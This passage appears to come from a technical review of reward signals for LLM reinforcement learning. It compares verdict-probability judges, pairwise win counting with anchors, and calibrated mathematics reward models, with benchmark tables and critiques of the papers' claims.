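Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the same narrowing in judges that had no special training. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score distribution was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the mean of the distribution as the score, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

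A probability of 0.99 may be justified when one response is clearly better, but it doesn't measure how much better, so two responses that both clearly beat the reference get almost the same reward. GRPO's normalisation also magnifies meaningless differences, such as those within a group whose scores all fall between 0.990 and 0.998.

### Counting wins instead

*RRC* discards the probabilities and uses only the verdicts. In its simpler version, the judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins.

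Suppose the policy writes four responses, W, X, Y and Z, listed from best to worst, and the judge gets all six pairwise comparisons right. Suppose also that W, X and Y are better than the reference response and Z is worse.

| Response | Wins | Reward from wins | After GRPO's normalisation | Verdict probability against the reference | After GRPO's normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
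| X | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Y | 1 | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Z | 0 | 0.0 | −1.34 | 0.01 | −1.73 |

Training with verdict probabilities pushes the policy equally towards W, X and Y, whereas training with win counts pushes it hardest towards W, and away from Y as well as Z.

A judge's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose it makes each comparison eight times and prefers W to X by 7 votes to 1, X to Y by 6 to 2, and Y to W by 5 to 3. All three also beat Z, so they tie with two wins each. *RRC* resolves such cycles by accepting the most decisive results first and dropping any later result that conflicts with them. Here it drops Y's narrow win over W, which leaves the order W, X, Y, Z.

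In a consistent ranking, four responses always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether W is slightly better than X or far better, and even if all four are equally good. Differences in win counts therefore can't reflect differences in quality, contrary to what the paper says. Its second version partly solves this by comparing each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses, written in advance by a reference policy. Two responses that beat the same anchors get the same reward, and a large difference in quality can produce a large gap in reward.

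With eight responses, the first version needs 28 comparisons per prompt, while the second needs 64 with the paper's eight anchors. The paper nevertheless presents anchors as the more efficient option and reports that training took 10.6 hours with them and 13.2 without. Anchors do require fewer comparisons when there are many responses and few anchors. *EnGRICH* instead runs a double-elimination tournament of pairwise comparisons and bases each response's reward on its final rank.

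### What win counting adds, and what it doesn't isolate

*RRC* trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer3 and used each to train a Llama policy of the same size. The policies reason before they answer, but the reward models saw only the final answers. *RRC* evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2, which measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, and on MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux, which have checkable answers.

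| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 52.7 |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Verdict probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 | 52.9 |
| Wins against other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
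| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 56.9 |

When rewards came from verdict probabilities, the judge that reasons trained a policy hardly better than the scalar model's, and slightly worse on the two tests with checkable answers. Similarly, CLoud's large gains in accuracy led to small gains in best-of-N. Counting wins raised the score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, compared with the better of the two probability methods on each test. On AlpacaEval2, counting wins against anchors accounted for 3.6 of the 5.5 points gained, and taking eight votes accounted for the other 1.9.

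The gain on MATH-500 is especially useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since with a 3-billion-parameter judge and the same number of judgements, averaging verdict probabilities gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval2, while counting wins among the responses gave 36.4%.

The comparison with the scalar model is less fair. The researchers gave HelpSteer3's written reasons only to the generative model, so some of the 8.1-point difference on AlpacaEval2 may come from better training data. The paper also includes no test of counting wins with the scalar model, which would be easy to do by checking how many anchors each response outscores. That test would show whether the gain comes from the judge's reasoning or from replacing scores with ranks.

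### Training with a calibrated score and no text

Agnihotri and Kapoor instead try to make the probability trustworthy. Their 26-billion-parameter reward model reads a solution to a mathematics problem and, without writing anything, gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the options, then fit two numbers on 1,024 labelled solutions so that, for example, about 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 should be correct.

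Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on this reward raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the actual answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave about 72.9%. Across 25,600 solutions that the policy wrote during training, the average gap between the stated probability and the true success rate was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same base model's ordinary token probabilities.

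The reward was less reliable when the policy trained only on problems it usually failed. The reward model gave solutions to these problems an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answers. A company ran this test on its own model, and the reward model was about 15 times the size of the policy. The comparison didn't include a judge that writes before scoring, so it can't show whether reasoning would have helped on the hard problems.
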